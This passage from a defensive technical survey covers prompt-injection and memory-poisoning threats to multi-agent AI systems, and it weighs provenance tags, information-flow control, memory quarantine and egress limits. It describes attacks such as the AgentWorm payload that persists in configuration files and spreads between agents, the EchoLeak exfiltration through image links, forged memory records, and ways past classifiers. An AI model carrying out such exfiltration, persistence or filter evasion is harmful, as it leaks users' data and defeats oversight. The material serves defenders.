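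The perfect score may not hold against new attacks. Marking alone also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari redesigned the attack to neutralise the symbol, and they report no similar attempt to defeat the combination. They also warn that automatically generated attacks might get past tagging.

The tag's main weakness in the false-price case is that it names only the latest sender. The purchasing agent correctly learns that the reporting agent wrote the brief, but not that the price came from the web page.

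Spotlighting marks the outside text itself. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,000 documents containing simple injected instructions. Without spotlighting, the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 60%. Putting symbols at the start and end of each document roughly halved that rate. Putting a symbol between all the words cut it to 3.1% in a summarising task, and encoding the whole document cut it to zero, though the model then made more mistakes in its ordinary work.

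These gains did not hold against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) measured success rates against spotlighting as low as 1% for fixed attacks and above 95% for attacks redesigned to beat it. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), spotlighting works mainly by disrupting how the model splits an injected instruction into tokens, while mostly preserving the quality of summaries. This does not stop the false price from spreading, because an agent that can still summarise the page accurately will repeat the £2. The agent's summary is also new text, so it lacks the marks that spotlighting added to the page.

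An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that developers train a model to follow when instructions conflict. Typically, the system prompt outranks the user, who outranks text returned by a tool. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with proposing the first trained version in 2024, and extends it from three levels to five. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that any fixed number of levels is too rigid for agents and allows arbitrarily many.

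Model providers now use instruction hierarchies, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations that found them brittle. Evidence on working agents is also limited. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that an earlier test that included tool outputs supplied them ready-made, so the model never chose and ran a tool itself.

A hierarchy also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that the model's training gives text more influence once it carries a privileged label. If the firm's software delivers the weekly brief to the purchasing agent as a user message, anything that survives from the web page gets the priority of a user message. Even with correct labels, the hierarchy has no conflict to resolve here, because £2 is consistent with every instruction.

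All these methods rely on the model to take the tag into account. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker who repeatedly tried to extract protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds, while a filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

### Signed messages

An agent that relays a battery recall only when it comes from the agent in charge needs proof of who sent it. A digital signature provides that proof. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

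A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that nobody misled the signer. In the price example, the research agent can sign its summary and the reporting agent can sign its brief. Both signatures would be valid and both agents honest, even though the price is wrong.

Signatures help more when each document also lists its sources. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) describes signed prompts that identify the prompt they came from. The firm could do the same with documents, so that the brief links to the summary and the summary links to the web page. The purchasing agent's software could then trace the price to its origin. The software that fetches documents should record these links, because an agent might leave out a source.

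Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, goes further and asks agents to prove what they claim to have done. A separate service records their tool calls in a log the agents cannot alter, and each message carries the log entries that support its claims. If a claim rests only on the agent's own report, the receiver's software marks it as unproven.

In a test with 712 false messages, PCM accepted 10, all of which cited something that had been true but no longer was, such as a test that passed before the code changed. Models of six deployed protocols accepted 504 to 712. PCM took about a millisecond to check a message. However, Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and the false claims were about things that such records can settle. In the false price example, the log could prove that the research agent fetched the page, but not that the component costs £2.

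Few agents sign their requests yet. In a 2025 index cited by *HDP* (2026), only one of 30 deployed agent systems did so. *HDP* proposes a protocol for keeping signed records of what a person has authorised, and presents the protocol as a way to establish accountability, not as a complete defence against injection.

### Labels that code enforces

Information-flow control uses rules, enforced by ordinary code, to limit what data from a given origin may influence or reach. It suits payloads with no harmful text because unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as content, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) observes.

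Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES. Its labels can record who might have written a piece of data and who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces x and y, the code computes the new label as follows:

- possible writers = writers of x ∪ writers of y
- permitted readers = readers of x ∩ readers of y

When two sources are combined, anyone who could have written either one could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If anyone could have written a web page, anyone could have influenced a summary based on it.

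For the research agent, FIDES would work like this:

1. The web tool returns the page, and the code labels it untrusted.
2. The code stores the page in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. A separate, quarantined model with no tools reads the page and summarises it. The code stores the summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the code checks the labels against a policy and blocks any call that breaks it.

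The planning model can also read a variable directly, but everything it does afterwards then carries that variable's label.

CaMeL, also from 2025, similarly separates a planning model from a quarantined model. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model writes a program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags the values that the quarantined model extracts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal version in which each tag lists the sources that influenced a value and the components that may read it. Outside text can change a value or determine which existing branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new action.

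If the labels are correct, FIDES guarantees that data does not flow directly to places the policy forbids. The guarantee does not cover what an observer might infer from the order or timing of an agent's actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none once FIDES enforced policies in code. The count leaves out attacks that altered some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data, so it could miss an attack that inserts a false price.

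The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setup | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% with no checks to 50% with FIDES. The ordinary agent with checks completed only 42%, because everything it read stayed in its context and restricted its later actions. Many of the failures were intentional, since banking tasks often required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks are meant to block. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. The drop in completion may be smaller with current models.

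The overhead can be large. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured it on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer.

| Setup | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.8 million | 13,000 |
| CaMeL | 3.0 million | 456,000 |
| FIDES | 51.7 million | 1.9 million |

CaMeL cost $5.40 in total and FIDES cost $76.07. The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, and operating a desktop is unlike exchanging short messages, so these ratios are a poor forecast for the six-agent firm. Their direction is still consistent with *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey that concludes that the overhead of existing methods limits their use where agents must respond quickly.

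### Keeping the label between agents

CaMeL and FIDES each protect a single agent, and the label can disappear when that agent writes to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database reader and a notification sender. The researchers asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database.

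The database reader and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

The false price can lose its label in the same way. The research agent's software records that the price came from the web, but if it saves the summary as plain text, the reporting agent's software can identify it only as an internal document. The label is then lost at the first hop, even if every agent runs FIDES. To prevent this, each message and stored entry has to keep its label.

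Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The data keeps its tags, and the receiving agent's planning model has access only to the instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks can therefore exploit the gap between agents, but those in the benchmark rarely did. Multi-CaMeL also lowered task completion, but less for the strongest models.

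These tests used no policies on the data itself, so they measured whether outside text could add an action but not whether it could corrupt a price. They also covered only hierarchies, in which one agent calls another as a tool, whereas the firm's six agents message one another freely and share a document store.

SafeFlow covers more of such a network. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), it passes risk labels along a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agent states. However, a language model supplies some of the information in the graph. *SafeFlow* (2026) acknowledges that this information can vary between runs, although the rules applied afterwards are fixed. SafeFlow therefore cannot guarantee protection.

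If nobody attached labels, the firm can try to trace a message's origin by comparing texts, but two rounds of summarising make this hard. *AGATE* (2026) found that provenance checks based on content had trouble with rewritten values and with legitimate reuse of the same content. The brief might call the supplier "the cheapest option" without mentioning £2, and a search for the number 2 would match many unrelated documents.

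*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) addresses this with NeuroTaint, which also looks for rewording, influence on decisions and content that returns through memory. Across 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint traced outside influence substantially better than FIDES. It works offline, so it could help explain a bad order but not stop one.

### What the policy has to cover

If both summaries preserve the label, the purchasing agent's software receives the price marked as something anyone on the web could have written. The outcome then depends on the policy for placing orders.

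FIDES allows a separate rule for each part of a tool call. For a message, a policy might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body. If the firm's order policy similarly requires a trusted supplier but accepts any price, the order goes through. The policy has to require a trusted price too, or send orders with untrusted prices to a person.

A false price can also corrupt a comparison between suppliers. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which a policy may accept because one bit is too little to carry an injected instruction, but that answer can still convey a false fact. If the question is whether this supplier is the cheapest, the false £2 price changes the answer from no to yes. Similarly, a CaMeL program that orders from the cheapest supplier would run exactly as written and still choose the wrong one.

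### When labels cover nearly everything

Strict labels spread quickly, because one untrusted source is enough to make a whole result untrusted. If each source is untrusted with probability u, independently of the others, a result based on n sources stays trusted with probability

(1 − u)ⁿ

With u at 5%, a summary of 20 sources stays trusted 36% of the time. A report based on five such summaries that share no sources stays trusted 0.6% of the time. Memory makes this worse. If the research agent's memory has one combined label, a single web page can make everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted. The firm must then block nearly every order or ask people to approve so many that they stop reading them.

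*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this effect without language models. The simulation marks some tool calls as sensitive and counts how many calls in a task end up with that label. Sensitive labels combine in the same way as untrusted ones, so the results should apply to both.

With five working agents and 20 calls per task, four of them sensitive, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal layout. A ring raised it by about 3 points. Linking every pair of agents directly did not raise it, because no agent had to relay data it did not need.

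Labels also spread less when there were more agents, but the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. A fully linked network has 15 links for six agents and 190 for twenty. In addition, Zhang, Zheng and Chen found that attackers steered groups more often when every agent could read every other agent's messages. The firm can act on both results by allowing direct links but sending each agent only the data its task needs.

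Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. The firm could, for example, let only the research agent open web pages and keep that agent's notes out of the other agents' memories. But Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone cannot stop labels from spreading too far, so some process has to clear them.

Clearing a label also carries a risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that strict rules would stop agents from following outside documentation, which they may have good reason to do. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might trust a document once an injection detector has passed it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee this way. The page with the false price contains no injection, so the detector would correctly pass it and the system would then trust the price.

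*Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that the mechanism that clears a label must sit outside the language model and resist manipulation, and suggests limiting each clearance to specific values. The firm could clear the price only after its software matches it to a quotation obtained through a known supplier contact. The clearance should cover only that price in that order, leaving the rest of the web page untrusted.

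### Which payloads provenance can stop

Enforced labels work best when a payload depends on an unauthorised action. If an outside email tells the scheduling agent to decline every Friday meeting, a policy can require such a change to come from a manager. The code enforcing the policy doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack. Rules on where agents may send data can use the same labels.

Refusals are harder to handle, because an agent may decline a task without making a tool call that a policy could block. If a planted document makes the research agent withhold a supplier's prices, the label can still show that the refusal depended on an outside document. The software could then send the refusal to a person.

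False content from a permitted source passes all these checks. Suppose an approved supplier's price list contains the £2 error, or an attacker has taken over the supplier's email account. The tag is accurate, the signature is valid and the policy allows the source, but the price is wrong. Only checking the price against a quotation or past orders would catch the error.

The firm can test this in an isolated copy of the system by planting a harmless false price on a web page and letting the agents work as usual. The tester checks after each hop whether the software still lists the page as a source, and finally whether the order tool stops. A second run, with the same price in an approved supplier's list, shows whether any other check catches the error. The firm can also measure how many orders carry an untrusted label in a normal week. If nearly all of them do, the label doesn't help anyone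 decide which orders to check.

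## Controlling what enters an agent's memory

An agent consults its memory in later tasks, so an attacker who gets one false statement into it can mislead the agent for months without sending anything else. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the effect of 360 plainly worded false statements that contained no instructions. They made up about 1.2% of the stored conversations that 120 test questions drew on, and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

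*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that an attack through an agent's memory appears as a normal write in one session and a normal read in another. A check that covers one session at a time therefore sees little evidence of the attack. Memory quarantine addresses this by keeping new entries separate from trusted memory until they pass a check.

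### Four stores with different risks

The six-agent firm keeps text in four kinds of store. The risk is higher when software loads the text automatically and when several agents read it.

| Store | When agents read it | What one bad entry can do | Who should write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and configuration files | At the start of every session | Change one agent's behaviour in every task | People, through a signed update |
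| Long-term notes | When a later task matches | Mislead one agent for months | The agent, through quarantine |
| Shared retrieval stores | When any agent searches them | Mislead several agents at once | Agents, through quarantine |
| Session context | Until the session ends | Mislead one agent in one task, unless it saves the text | Any source |

Scheduled task lists belong with the identity files, although they look like ordinary notes. A task list that the software loads every hour has the same weakness as the identity files in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chain experiments, because the agent sees its text automatically. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, examined three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 places where an agent could write text that the software later put back into the model's context. The text returned in the user's message in 26 of these places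 and in the system prompt in the other 5. Models followed hostile text more often when it returned in the user's message, though the paper gives no rates.

### The quarantine procedure

1. The software writes each new entry to a holding area that agents cannot search. The firm can hold every entry or only those based on outside text. Holding everything is safer, but it delays useful notes. If this step fails, agents use entries that nobody has promoted. A tester can look for this by placing a harmless marker in the holding area and asking an agent about it.

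2. The software attaches the entry's origin. It should take the origin from the channel the text arrived on, because a writer can lie. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, planted entries labelled as the agent's own verified reasoning, and simple provenance checks accepted them. As in FIDES, a summary should carry the label of its least trusted source. Signs of failure include trusted entries with no traceable source and, as Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, suggests, an unusual number of trusted entries from one channel.

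3. A check decides whether the entry may leave the holding area. It can examine the text, the origin or agreement with other sources, or it can ask a person. A check that is too strict produces a growing backlog, and agents ask for facts they have already received. A check that is too lax may show no sign until the work goes wrong, so the firm should regularly plant harmless false entries in an isolated copy.

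4. The software promotes the entry or lets it expire. Short lifetimes limit the damage and lower the reproduction number R, because an affected agent has fewer meetings before it recovers. They also discard facts that stay useful for years, such as contract terms. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) tested a store of 1,118 entries, 409 of them poisoned. Without the component that retires old entries, the poisoned ones never stopped being available. Expired entries that still appear in retrieval logs show that this step has failed.

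5. The software keeps earlier versions. Daily snapshots are simple, while a log of every change allows finer repairs. Products differ here. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense* lists quarantine, snapshots and rollback among the features of a tool from OWASP, a software security foundation. Vectorize's own product has dropped quarantine and offers no rollback. A firm may not discover that its snapshots are unusable until it needs one, so it should practise restoring them.

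### When stored text returns to the context

Zha and Wang call the underlying danger temporal re-entry. An agent writes text from an outside source to a file, the software later loads the file into a model's context, and the model takes a high-risk action. High-risk actions are those that can save, run or pass on the text, such as writing to trusted memory or messaging another agent. The steps may be weeks apart, and ordinary permissions allow each of them. When Zha and Wang turned off file writing in one framework, hostile text no longer persisted but could still spread. When they turned off only messaging, the text could still persist but no longer spread. Turning off both stopped the attack but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

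Their defence, RTW-A, breaks the sequence at a different point for each type of text:

- Agents cannot change identity and policy files while running.
- The software refuses to load a file containing outside text into the context of an agent that can take high-risk actions. Ordinary code may still read the file and return a limited result, such as an error code.
- New memories go to a holding area. The software promotes an entry only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, has a permitted scope, carries limited authority and has an expiry date. The model can propose an entry but cannot approve it.
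- After an agent reads an email or web page, the software blocks its high-risk actions or requires approval for them. This lasts until the context is reset or a check outside the model clears the text.

The paper proves that attacker-controlled text cannot be written to a file, return to an agent and then lead to a high-risk action, however many agents or files are involved. If the text was written to a file earlier, the software stops it from returning. If it arrives from outside for the first time, the agent may read it but cannot then take a high-risk action.

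The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and action, that labels stay with files across sessions, and that clean files are correctly identified when the system starts. It also treats everything a model writes after reading outside text as untrusted until something other than the model clears it.

The six-agent firm would find these conditions hard to meet. Its mail agent reads outside text all day, so each message it sends to the purchasing agent would need approval. If the firm approved those messages automatically, the guarantee would no longer cover them. Promoting text to trusted memory leaves another gap, because promotion counts as clearing the text. If outside suppliers are a permitted source, the false supplier claim can fit the format and be promoted.

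Zha and Wang report few measurements. Without the defence, they infected three agents in a row in each framework, with no human action after the first message. They tested the defence on only one framework and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. They give only pass-or-fail results, report no test against attacks adapted to the defence, and withhold how much time it adds until the affected developers have had time to respond.

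### When the promotion check is a harm filter

Quarantine works only as well as the check that decides which entries to promote into memory. Karunanidhi tested a four-stage filter that looked for malformed entries, secrets and injected instructions, with a language model as the last stage. The filter detected injections well, catching 83.2% of indirect ones and flagging only 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious words, but it refused none of the 360 false statements.

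Louck used a language model to score stored entries for malice and tested a range of blocking thresholds. A threshold that allowed every legitimate action also allowed 25.9% of attacks. Reducing that to 3.7% meant allowing only a third of legitimate actions. A harm filter would therefore hold the supplier claim for a while and then promote it, and agents might trust the claim more because it had passed a check.

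### Consensus checks and forged records

Comparing an entry with other memories gives a check more to work with. A-MemGuard, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, introduced, does this each time an agent receives a query:

1. It retrieves several related memories.
2. The model reasons from each memory separately.
3. The software drops memories that lead to unusual reasoning.
4. It saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson, which the agent consults before similar actions.

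Wei and colleagues report that this defence cut attack success by over 95% with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The reduction was over 97% for an agent working with medical records, but smaller, at more than 60%, for attacks that entered memory indirectly through ordinary queries.

The method assumes that most memories are sound. Karamchandani and colleagues defeated it by planting entries that cited one another until they formed the majority. Honest agents can also produce a majority of wrong entries. If a search returns five entries about the component and four derive from the supplier email, the check may drop the only correct one. The method also struggles at the start, when there is only one entry, and an adapted version that *MemForm* (2026) tested skips the consensus check in that case. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that the method does not suit memories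 that store plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

Karamchandani and colleagues built a defence, SENTINEL, to detect forged records of an agent's past work, such as a false note that a safety check has already been done. It reduced attack success to as low as 0% and added less than a millisecond per write. It raised no false alarms on 326 benign records, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.9%.

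However, *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) found that an attacker who knew which warning signs SENTINEL looks for could defeat it entirely by using a language model to reword the forgeries. The paper's own defence checks each claimed safety step against a protected log of actions that actually ran, at 0.12% of the cost of one model call. Like Ghosh's log of tool calls, this check cannot show whether the supplier claim is true.

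### The difficulty of setting trust scores

Some systems rank memories by combining similarity to the question with trust in the source. Leaving out minor terms, Karunanidhi's system used

score = s × similarity + t × trust

A trusted entry stays ahead of an untrusted one if the untrusted entry's advantage in similarity is less than

t × (difference in trust) / s

With the default settings (s = 0.60, t = 0.15 and a trust difference of 0.7), this limit is 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity by reusing the wording of the questions, so the trust score had no significant effect. Changing s to 0.45 and t to 0.35 raised the limit to 0.544. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

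| Stored material | No trust score | Stronger trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false statements are untrusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False statements and some irrelevant genuine text are untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No attack, but the evidence needed is untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% is too favourable, because the stronger score also removed irrelevant text that could distract the model. The last row is closest to the firm's situation, since most genuine news about suppliers comes from outside. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved text that may be untrusted, but has not tested this.

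Other ways of setting trust also have weaknesses. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that when a system judges trust from content, a false entry can score highly if it is worded confidently. The paper's alternative uses the lower of the content score and a score for the entry's origin, and keeps the origin score attached as information passes through intermediaries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reduces trust in entries as they age, which helps to phase out old poisoned entries but could also rank a new false claim above an older correct one.

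### Origin, corroboration, approval and read-only files

Louck's own defence limits what a memory entry can influence based on where it came from. Outside text can inform an answer but cannot determine consequential actions, such as payments or changes to settings. The same restriction applies to summaries and tool outputs based on that text. Lifting it requires two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that specific action.

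In tests on eight models, most of them from 2025, attackers tried to hide a memory entry's origin through summaries, trusted tools or several planted copies. They succeeded in 68% of runs with no defence, 68% with trust scores based on content and 47% with a system that tracked which entries were derived from which others. With origin-based authority they never succeeded, and all corroborated legitimate actions still went through. Louck designed both the defence and the tests, which used simplified versions of the competing defences.

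The defence kept the origin labels in a separate record, so it also worked with Mem0, a widely used memory framework that rewrites what it stores. The defence does not stop an agent from repeating a false claim in an answer, so the supplier claim could still reach the monthly report.

Louck's study leaves out memory shared between agents. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested this with small models and found that an origin check cut successful poisoning between agents from about 63% to 3%. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) adds checks when an agent writes, retrieves, promotes or reuses another agent's memory, but warns that forged origin records may evade them.

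The four controls cover different failures, as the next table shows.

| Control | What it can stop | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Consequential actions based on outside text | Errors from trusted sources | Genuine outside news has to wait |
| Corroboration | A false claim from one source | Sources with a shared error | Many facts have only one good source |
| Human approval | Claims a person can verify | Claims approved without checking | Staff time |
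| Read-only files | Changes to identity and policy | False facts in notes | People must make every update |

For corroboration, sources count as independent only if different organisations or departments run them and they do not share data. When an attacker controlled two trusted sources in the same domain, a simple count of sources let 67% of attacks through, while a check that treated the two as one source stopped every attack. When the two compromised sources were independent, 67% of attacks still succeeded, and requiring a third source reduced that to zero.

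Only the component maker can settle the supplier claim, so a rule requiring two sources would never promote it, and a person has to decide. If each of the six agents proposes 50 entries a day and each entry takes a minute to review, reviewing them all would take five hours a day. Asking for approval only when an entry would affect an order, payment or safety decision should take far less time, and the reviewer can then see what is at stake. In Louck's design, an approval covers one action with fixed details, so changing the payee afterwards cancels the approval.

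### The cost on ordinary traffic

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. A language model that checked each message before storage wrongly blocked 0.4% of messages and increased token use by 1.5%. Another check, which judged memories at retrieval, dropped 2.2% of them and increased token use by 3.0%. Because each question drew on ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two removals were justified.

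Neither check measurably reduced accuracy, though the study could have missed a drop of a few points. A provenance check and a filter for suspicious phrases used no tokens but blocked nothing. The provenance result is uninformative because the conversations had no record of origin. Bhowmik thinks the retrieval check made more mistakes because it read short extracts without the original message or the question. A promotion check should therefore be given the source text as well as the proposed entry.

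### Cleaning up one entry and three summaries

Suppose the firm promotes the mail agent's summary of the supplier email on 1 March. On 15 March, the component maker confirms that production will continue. By then, three other entries depend on the summary:

- The purchasing agent's note records that the component is going out of production.
- The monthly report repeats the claim, which the reporting agent took from that note.
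- The research agent's supplier comparison ranks the replacement supplier first, without mentioning production.

A text search for the claim finds the note and the report but misses the comparison, which may be the entry most likely to cause a bad order.

The firm should first pause promotion and end all six agents' sessions, since an agent with the claim in its context could write it back to memory. It should then hide the summary and the original email from the agents, keeping copies for the investigation.

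If every entry lists its sources, the software can follow the links from the summary to the note and the comparison, and from the note to the report. If those links are missing, the operator can use the retrieval log, which takes longer. The operator lists every task that read the summary and every entry those tasks wrote, then repeats the search for each entry. If this yields 22 entries, a person must read all 22 to find the three affected ones, but the search does not depend on how the entries are worded.

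The firm can delete the note because it contains only the false claim. The firm needs to rebuild the report and the comparison from their remaining sources. Removing a sentence would not correct the comparison, because the claim changed its ranking.

Restoring the snapshot from 28 February would remove all four bad entries without any tracing. But if the agents promoted 40 entries a day over those 14 days, the firm would also lose 556 good entries, one of which might record a battery recall. Rerunning the two weeks without the email would not reproduce the good entries exactly. After a filter blocked one message in one of Bhowmik's conversations, only 31% of the system's later answers matched the originals word for word. Karunanidhi could restore a memory store exactly because he had recorded the identifier of every planted entry and no agent had summarised those entries. A full rollback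 is a better choice for identity files, where it would discard few legitimate changes, or when the firm cannot trace what an entry affected.

To check the repair, the firm can start two copies of the agent from the same saved state, clean the memory of one, and ask both which supplier to use. The cleaned copy should no longer favour the replacement supplier because of the claim. *MemSecBench* (2026) similarly starts its tests of memory use and forgetting from one saved state. Someone must also review the orders and messages sent since 1 March, because repairing memory cannot undo them. The component maker's confirmation can then go into memory with its source attached, so that an agent that finds an old copy of the claim also finds the correction.

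## Controlling links and outgoing traffic

A memory entry that contains a link can pass every check when an agent saves it and still do harm later, because someone outside the firm controls the linked page and can change it. Egress control limits the outside addresses, recipients and services an agent can reach. It restricts what an agent can do after reading a bad message, so it does not depend on detecting the message.

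### What the text of a link leaves out

Suppose the supplier email ends with a link to a price list. A filter that scores only the email can check the link's address, which looks ordinary, but not the page. If the filter also opens the page, it can check only the current contents. The purchasing agent may follow the link a week later, after the site's owner has changed the prices or added instructions.

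An address can also carry data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page sends the site the full address, which the site commonly logs. If an agent adds a customer's details to the end of a link, the site's owner receives them as soon as the agent requests the page. The user may not notice, because software often makes such requests in the background to load an image or preview a link.

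Fetching pages is also part of an agent's normal work, so a hostile request is hard to pick out. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that summarised web pages containing hostile instructions. The agent sent secret data to an outside server in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on its replies missed 95% of the successful attacks because the summaries looked normal. The agent ran on a small, older model with the secrets already in its context, so the 89% is a poor estimate for current products. The weakness of reply checks applies more generally, because they do not cover requests an agent makes before it replies.

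Telling an agent to keep a secret adds little protection. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), the more effective attacks succeeded in 31.9% of trials with a confidentiality instruction and 38.1% without one, a difference within the margin of error. The surrounding product seems to matter more. A model accessed through an API leaked in up to 100% of trials, while ChatGPT leaked in none of 48. The paper does not identify the cause of this difference, so an operator should test the product as deployed.

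### AgentWorm and instructions on a web page

*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack, since renamed AgentWorm, on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. The attack reached agents through a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace or a direct message in a group chat. The payload collected details of the host computer, wasted computing power or fetched further instructions from a web address. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the payload in its configuration file, carried it out after a restart and passed it on.

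The published success rates differ because the researchers added models. The first version, from March 2026, reported 85% over 180 trials on one model, Minimax-M2.5. A larger test of 1,800 trials on four models gave 64.5%, and the current version, with five models, gives 63%. The attack still succeeded in 84% of trials on Minimax-M2.5, but in only 40% on Kimi-K2.5. Repeated attempts raised the rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

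In the early tests on Minimax-M2.5, the payload stayed in the configuration file through all 15 restarts and ran after 12 of them. Three of five chains reached the five-hop limit, and 20 of 22 attempted hops succeeded. These chains used direct messages, which agents gradually reworded into vaguer instructions. A link keeps the instructions intact because every agent reads the same page, so blocking the page removes the unaltered copy.

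With the fetching payload, an attacker can change what infected agents do by editing the page. The researchers argue that this payload also avoids controls on shell commands (typed commands that run programs on a computer) because an agent can open the page with its web tool. Their later tests do not demonstrate this, because the payload in those tests fetched its page with a shell command, so shell restrictions blocked it along with the other two payloads. The argument still applies to an agent with a separate web tool, and an operator should restrict both that tool and shell commands.

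The next table shows how two of OpenClaw's built-in controls performed on four models.

| Setup | Saved the payload | Carried it out | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Shell restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shell restrictions cut the rate of complete success to zero, but agents passed the attack on almost as often as before. If each agent has five contacts, R falls only from about 3.8 to 3.5. The sandbox, an isolated environment that discards file changes when a session ends, worked because the attack needed a lasting change to the configuration file. Read-only configuration files should help for the same reason. Neither control would stop a false claim in an ordinary message, and isolating files does not limit which addresses an agent can reach.

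Written warnings were less effective. General advice to be careful lowered the success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data brought it to 53%, and a further rule against changing configuration files brought it to 37%.

Zhang and colleagues propose four further defences: separating trusted from untrusted text in the context, checking signatures on configuration files, requiring human approval for risky actions such as web fetches, and vetting add-ons. They did not fully test any of them. A test on Hermes Agent, another framework, suggests that vetting add-ons by pattern matching is easy to evade. The Hermes scanner blocked the original payloads every time but passed every adapted version, and the adapted attack succeeded in 57% of trials.

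### EchoLeak and the permitted domain

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a deployed product that answers employees' questions from their firm's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could obtain data from Copilot's context by sending an employee one email. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot's answer then contained an image whose address carried the data, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically.

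Several safeguards failed. Microsoft's injection classifier passed the email, which read like instructions to its human recipient. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing them. The browser would load images only from permitted domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser sent its request to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

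The browser made the first request, so limits on Copilot's own tools would not have been enough. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let a customer's administrator prevent the attack. His employer at the time, Aim Security, sold protection against such attacks, but Microsoft also treated the flaw as serious. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

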